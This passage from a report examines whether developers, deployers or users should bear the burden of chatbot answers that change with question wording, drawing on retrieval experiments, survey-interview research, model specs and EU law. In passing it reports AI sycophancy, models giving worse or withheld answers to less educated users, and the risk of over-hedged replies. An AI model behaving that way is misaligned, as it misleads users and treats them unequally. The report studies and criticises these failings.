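The researchers, from the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, measured this on six benchmarks. For each wording, their software retrieved the five best-matching passages from Wikipedia. They measured the overlap between two wordings' passages by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of five that share two passages score 25%, and sets that share three score 43%. Llama-3.1-8B then answered with deterministic decoding, and a judge model scored how well the answers to different wordings agreed. For the last column of the table, the researchers supplied the same passages with every wording.

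| Benchmark | Overlap of passages | Agreement, own passages | Agreement, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 32.5% | 77.8 | 88.5 |
| HotpotQA (short answers) | 46.0% | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (several steps) | 52.4% | 65.5 | 76.4 |
| MuSiQue (several steps) | 36.6% | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 27.1% | 62.8 | 74.2 |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 38.9% | 53.2 | 68.2 |

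On TriviaQA, two wordings of the same question typically shared only two or three of their five passages. Using the same passages for both wordings removed about half of the disagreement between answers on TriviaQA and between a quarter and two-fifths on the other benchmarks. The rest came from the model responding differently to the wording itself.

In the experiment, the shared passages came from a search with the original question, but a deployer has only what the user typed. The software could convert each question to a standard form and search with that, or search with several wordings and pool the results. Either should make the passages retrieved for different users more similar, and an extra search usually costs much less than an extra reply. The choice of passages then matters more, because a bad set affects everyone. If the passages about vitamin C were all about doses, the chatbot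 might recommend a dose to every user, including those who had asked whether the vitamin works.

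## Who should bear the burden

Deployers can reduce some wording effects without retraining a model, and users can avoid a few, but that doesn't settle who should bear the burden. "Burden" here means the work of preventing wrong answers caused by wording. It is separate from legal liability, which decides who pays after something has gone wrong, although one theory of liability is useful here.

### The case for developers

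The argument for giving most of the work to developers has four premises:

1. The same factual question deserves the same factual answer.
2. Users can't see which wording will fail.
3. Developers can reduce the failures more cheaply than millions of users can.
4. The burden of preventing a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply.

The principle about cheap prevention comes from the law of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should keep down the sum of two costs, the harm that accidents do and the expense of preventing them. That usually means placing the burden on the "cheapest cost avoider". In a simplified form, if party *i* spends *C* on precautions that prevent a share *r* of the harm *H*, the total cost is

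$$\text{total}_i = C_i + (1 - r_i)H$$

Suppose mistakes caused by wording do £10 million of harm a year. If the developer could prevent half of it for £2 million, the total cost of harm and prevention would fall to £7 million. If users could prevent 60% of it by spending time worth £8 million, the total would rise to £12 million. The developer should therefore act, even though the users' precautions would prevent more harm. But if the developer's method prevented only a tenth of the harm, the total would be £11 million, which is worse than doing nothing.

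The premise that a factual question should get the same answer however it is worded is attractive because people already hold professionals to it. A pharmacist who told one customer that vitamin C prevents colds and another that it doesn't, because they phrased the question differently, would be bad at the job. One could object that wording carries information a sensible listener uses, but that information is mostly about what the asker believes or needs, which justifies changing the explanation but not the fact.

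Questions that the model can't answer are a more serious problem, because making its guesses consistent would only hide the fact that they are guesses. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, a confident wrong answer is the worst reply even if the model gives it for every wording of the question. The premise that a model should give the same answer to every wording still holds if "the same answer" includes the same admission of doubt.

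Users normally see one reply to one wording, and they may not know what instructions the deployer has given the model. A cautious user could ask the same yes-or-no question twice in different words. If the model is right 80% of the time with each wording, and the replies are independent, the two replies will agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. This check is useful, but it leaves the user without an answer in the other 32% of cases and fails for popular misconceptions.

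The premise is too strong for some leaning wordings. A person can learn that "I'm sure it does" invites agreement, and Dubois and colleagues advise users to ask whether something is true rather than say they believe it. The premise holds much better for neutral rewordings, since even researchers with access to a model's internal computation have had little success predicting which wording would work better. It also holds for false presuppositions, because people who believe an assumption don't see it as a mistake in the question.

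Developers can address the problem with less total effort than users because people ask so many questions. Spending five extra seconds on the phrasing of each of a billion questions would take users about 1.4 million hours. A developer can change a model once for everyone. Dubois and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than GPT-4o because their developers had trained them against sycophancy. Relying on developers is also risky, because one bad update can reach every user. Pres and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users grew frustrated with its sycophancy.

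The best reason to doubt the premise about cost is that nobody knows how well any training method would remove wording effects from a frontier model's factual answers. Much of the research used small models, and training a model to answer consistently can spread a wrong answer to every wording. Pres and colleagues are also pessimistic about the alternatives, arguing that prompt engineering is unlikely to succeed as long as training scores each reply separately. They advocate a rival method, but their point about training is reasonable.

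Measuring how much a model's answers change with wording takes much less effort than preventing the changes. A careful test needs only about 9,000 replies from each model, and the results would help everyone who builds on the model. There is therefore a stronger case for requiring developers to run such tests and publish the results than for requiring them to guarantee stable answers.

Calabresi's principle can look unfair to a developer when a user could easily have avoided the mistake. It might also make users careless, though this is probably a minor worry because a user who gets a wrong answer still suffers for it. A bigger risk is that developers would protect themselves by making models hedge every reply, and users would have to look elsewhere for answers. Any rule that requires developers to provide stable answers would therefore have to count useless answers as failures.

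Under this principle, who bears the burden also depends on the kind of mistake, since a pharmacy may be best placed to prevent some mistakes and its customer may be best placed to prevent others.

### What pollsters do about wording

Pollsters accept much of the burden of wording. Before a survey, they try out questions on a small group to find the ones that people misread. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) also requires its members to disclose the exact wording of the questions behind their published results. Outsiders can then find mistakes that these trials missed, as Gallup did when it tested Roper's question about the Holocaust against a plainer one.

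A pretested question can still confuse people whose circumstances are unusual. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) gives the example of someone who baby-sits for several families and is asked whether they have more than one job. In a strictly standardised interview, everyone has to hear the same words, so the interviewer can't explain the question and may say only "Whatever it means to you." In a conversational interview, the interviewer reads the same question but can then explain that the survey counts all the baby-sitting as one job.

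Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad compared the two methods in a laboratory experiment in 1997. Professional interviewers asked questions from government surveys, and people answered on behalf of fictional characters, so the researchers knew the right answers. When a character's circumstances clearly fitted the question, both methods gave nearly perfect accuracy. When the fit was unclear, conversational interviewing raised accuracy by almost 60%, but conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

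The later study tested the method on real households. In a standardised telephone interview, 227 Americans answered ten factual questions about their housing and purchases. About a week later they answered the same questions again, with 118 randomly assigned to another standardised interview and 109 to a conversational one.

| Result of the second interview | Standardised | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
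| Answers that differed from the first interview | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Reported purchases that fitted the survey's definitions | 57% | 95% |

In the first interview, one person said that five people lived in the home. In the second, the interviewer explained that the survey excludes anyone away at school, and the person changed the answer to four. A higher rate of changed answers is normally a bad sign in a repeated survey, but here the changes brought answers closer to the official definitions. Conrad and Schober had no purchase records to check, so their evidence that people understood the questions better is stronger than their evidence that the final answers were more accurate.

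People rarely realised they needed help. In the transcribed conversational interviews, respondents asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, although the interviewers had encouraged them to ask. The interviewers clarified 143 of the questions, nearly always without a request. Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing* summarises two further laboratory studies in which people understood questions best when interviewers explained terms both on request and whenever they suspected confusion. A chatbot that waits for users to notice a problem would probably miss most problems too.

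Better questions wouldn't have been enough, because people misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of the definition of household furniture, and a question that spelled out all 26 would be unreadable. A rewrite might have helped more with other questions, such as the one about moving expenses, where most of the confusion came from people who counted their own travel costs or the rental of a truck.

Supporters of standardised interviews worried that interviewers would mislead people or each add their own slant. In the transcribed interviews, the five conversational interviewers explained definitions correctly for 116 of 121 questions, but five interviewers are too few to show much about how a larger workforce would do. However, *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) found in a national face-to-face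 survey that conversational interviewing improved answers without substantially increasing the differences between interviewers.

### Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

There are two possible reasons to make pollsters responsible for the effects of question wording in surveys. They have the expertise and the budget, and they know what their questions mean. A chatbot's developer also has the expertise and the budget, but its product answers questions instead of asking them, and only the user knows what those questions mean.

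Who should bear the burden depends on the kind of mistake. "Does regular use of vitamin C keep people from catching colds?" has one sensible meaning, so a user would add nothing by explaining it further, and the burden should fall on the developer, who can improve the model. But the search phrase "vitamin C colds" could be about prevention or treatment, and even an expert developer can't know which one a particular user had in mind, so the user is better placed to clarify it.

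Pretesting is also harder for developers than for survey agencies. An agency can try out ten questions thoroughly, but a developer can test only a sample of what people will type. The sample needs to include clumsy, abbreviated and misspelled questions, or it will show only how the model answers careful writers.

A telephone interviewer can also listen for signs of confusion. Conrad reports a study of surveys in which hesitant speech and an averted gaze helped identify unreliable answers. A typed question contains few such signs. However, a chatbot can avoid much of what made conversational interviews so long, because it can tell the user how it understood the question in one sentence instead of starting a discussion.

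The duty to publish question wording carries over fairly well. Developers could publish separate accuracy figures for neutral wordings and for wordings that lean toward one answer. A deployer whose software rewrites questions could show the customer the rewritten version above the reply. A customer who asked whether vitamin C shortens colds would then notice if the software had changed the question to whether it prevents them.

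### Fairness between users

If getting a right answer takes skill at phrasing questions, people with less of that skill will get fewer right answers. Suppose careful phrasing raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 85%, and 80% of graduates but only 40% of other people phrase their questions carefully. Graduates would then get a right answer 82% of the time and everyone else 76%. A developer who made the model equally accurate with careless phrasing would raise both groups to 85%.

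Models can also answer some people less accurately for reasons other than phrasing. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) compared replies to users who differed in education, English proficiency and country of origin. All the models performed worse to some degree for users with less education, weaker English or both. Being from outside the United States mattered much less for users with more formal education. The Claude model in the study also withheld information more often from less educated users.

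The researchers suggest that models may have absorbed a common human prejudice against non-native speakers. They also suspect that people who rate replies during training reward answers that confirm their own beliefs, and that raters with less expertise are more likely to be wrong. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison of users doesn't test either.

The study gave models from 2024 short descriptions of the user, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. It is still relevant to who should bear the burden, because learning to phrase questions better would not help someone who gets a worse answer for mentioning where they went to school. It also shows that a developer can't assume a fix that works on average will work for everyone. A fair test of wording would include questions written by people with limited English and report the results for those questions separately.

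The survey evidence gives some reason to prefer having the answerer help over teaching the asker. In Conrad and Schober's household study, conversational interviewing changed more answers than standardised interviewing did, regardless of the respondents' education. However, only 17 of the 227 respondents had no high school diploma, so the study provides little evidence about the least educated.

The digital skills lessons that Science in Parliament recommends are still useful, especially if they teach people to check replies against a reliable source, which helps with every kind of error. But a policy that relied on lessons would leave people exposed to errors until they had taken one, and those with the least schooling would probably wait longest.

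### What should stay with users and deployers

The case for putting the burden on developers is weakest when a mistake comes from missing information. A model can't infer from a question about vitamin C that the asker is a marathon runner. If it gives an answer meant for an ordinary person, the asker can most easily correct it.

Specialists may also want control over the exact wording. A doctor who asks about "prophylaxis" may want prevention strictly separated from treatment, and a survey researcher who types in a double negative may want to see how the model handles it. Software that silently turned both questions into plain English would remove a distinction the asker had chosen. In its October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI similarly warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

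This is a good argument against hidden rewriting, but it doesn't justify leaving neutral wording to users. The doctor chose "prophylaxis" deliberately, but hardly anyone chooses "regular use of" over "taking" to get a different factual answer.

Deployers know things about the setting that the developer and the model may not. A pharmacy knows whether its chatbot serves pharmacists or the public, which documents the chatbot searches, and what mistakes customers have complained about. OpenAI notes in its 2025 Spec that a model running inside another company's application can't tell whether there is a separate end user. A deployer could therefore require the chatbot to check whether a product works for the user's purpose before answering any question about its dose. The developer of a general model has no reason to impose this check on a chatbot for chemists.

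In the same document, OpenAI gives deployers broad freedom and expects those who restrict users too much to lose business. Competition may discourage obvious faults, such as a chatbot refusing ordinary requests. It is much less likely to discourage hidden sensitivity to wording, because customers who see one confident reply do not know that someone else got the opposite one. Deployers should therefore test their own products as well as relying on the developer's figures, especially if they have added retrieval.

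### What companies and laws say now

OpenAI has publicly come close to accepting the main burden. According to TechYes, an earlier version of the Model Spec called for ChatGPT to give the same factual answer however a question is phrased. Joanne Jang of OpenAI said users shouldn't feel they have to "carefully engineer their prompt" to stop the model from simply agreeing with them.

The October 2026 revision keeps at least part of this aim. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless asked to take a side. Constantin doesn't mention the sentence about phrasing, so it is unclear whether the revision kept it. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI seems unlikely to have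 weakened the aim deliberately.

A rule about phrasing would cover more than a rule against telling people what they want to hear. Both cover wording such as "I'm sure it does", but only the rule about phrasing clearly covers a change from "taking" to "regular use of", which gives no hint of what anyone wants to hear.

A model may also fall short of its written aims. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a target that the company can train models toward and evaluate them against. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That overall score combines many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often a factual answer changes with the wording.

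Anthropic takes a more general approach in its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to be truthful, to be as confident as the evidence warrants, and to avoid sycophancy. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's emphasis on rules of action. If Claude met Anthropic's aims, its answers about vitamin C would be stable, since the evidence doesn't depend on who asks or how. But outsiders can more easily test a specific rule about phrasing.

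European law places the relevant duties on companies rather than on the people who ask questions. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff, and others operating AI systems for them, had sufficient "AI literacy", but it didn't require customers to learn how to phrase a question.

The 2024 text of the Act also required providers of systems it classed as high-risk to give deployers instructions for use. These systems had to be accurate and robust, including against errors and inconsistencies that arise when people interact with them. A system that changed its answer after a neutral rewording could plausibly fail that standard. But a general chatbot answering a question about vitamins would not normally count as high-risk, so these duties would not apply in the ordinary case.

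Official advice divides the work more evenly. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, suggest that developers add a system prompt instruction to turn a user's statement into a question. In this report's terms, that is often the deployer's job. Their separate advice to users is a sensible precaution while models remain sycophantic, but it doesn't mean users should bear the responsibility permanently.

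### Dividing the burden in three cases

The burden should fall most clearly on the developer when a rewording is neutral. Suppose one person asks whether "taking vitamin C regularly" prevents colds, another asks whether "regular use of vitamin C" keeps people from catching them, and a chatbot gives them opposite answers. Neither person left anything out or could have predicted the failure. Asking them to phrase the question better would be pointless, because both wordings are good.

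The deployer shares the burden if its search software caused the answers to differ. This is simple to test by giving the model the same documents with both wordings and repeating the test several times. If the answers match, the deployer should make its searches less dependent on the wording. If they still differ, the model itself is sensitive to the wording, and the developer is better placed to fix that, though the search software may also be at fault.

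The deployer has to do more when a question contains a false presupposition. If a customer asks how much vitamin C to take regularly to prevent colds, the developer should have trained the model to answer that no dose is known to prevent them in most people. The training also has to include questions with true presuppositions, or the model may start to dispute questions that contain no mistake.

In a similar example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user begins "So you know how the Earth is flat?" The recommended reply states the scientific consensus and asks why the user is interested. If the user simply insists, the model should hold its position without trying to persuade them further. In the pharmacy, the customer might answer that they want to take vitamin C anyway. The chatbot could then give the British recommendation of 40 milligrams a day, as long as it didn't present this as a dose for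 preventing colds.

OpenAI lists this kind of gentle correction among its guidelines, the weakest level of instruction in the Spec. A deployer can override a guideline, even unintentionally. If the pharmacy's system prompt told the chatbot to reply with only a dose, the customer might get a number and no correction. The developer would have done its part, and the burden would fall on the pharmacy. The customer is responsible only for reading any correction the chatbot gives.

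With an ambiguous question, the user has to supply the meaning, but the model should make that easy. It can ask, guess, or answer more than one reading. If *p* is the probability that its best guess is right, *L* is the cost to the user of an answer to the wrong question, and *c* is the cost of being asked, it should ask when

$$(1-p)L > c$$

If answering a clarifying question takes the user ten seconds and a wrong guess wastes thirty, a model that is 90% sure of the meaning should guess, because guessing wastes only three seconds on average. If three meanings are equally likely, guessing wastes twenty seconds on average, so the model should ask. When a wrong guess could lead someone to take the wrong medicine, the potential harm is so large that even a small doubt justifies a question.

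The examples in OpenAI's 2025 Spec fit this rule. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the user means the city in New York, say so, and invite a correction. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, it should find out whether the user means the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Japanese baseball team, unless it already knows which one the user follows. If a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, it should ask for the medication's name.

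Stating an assumption is often the best compromise because it lowers *L*. If the reply says which Rochester it is about, the user can correct a wrong guess at once, but they may not notice the mistake in an unexplained list of colleges. Once the model has stated its reading, it is fair to expect the user to correct a wrong one.

For "vitamin C colds", the model may not need to ask a clarifying question. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec, the model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous question where possible. It could answer that taking vitamin C regularly doesn't prevent colds in most people but shortens them slightly. If the user is training for a marathon, though, they would have to say so.
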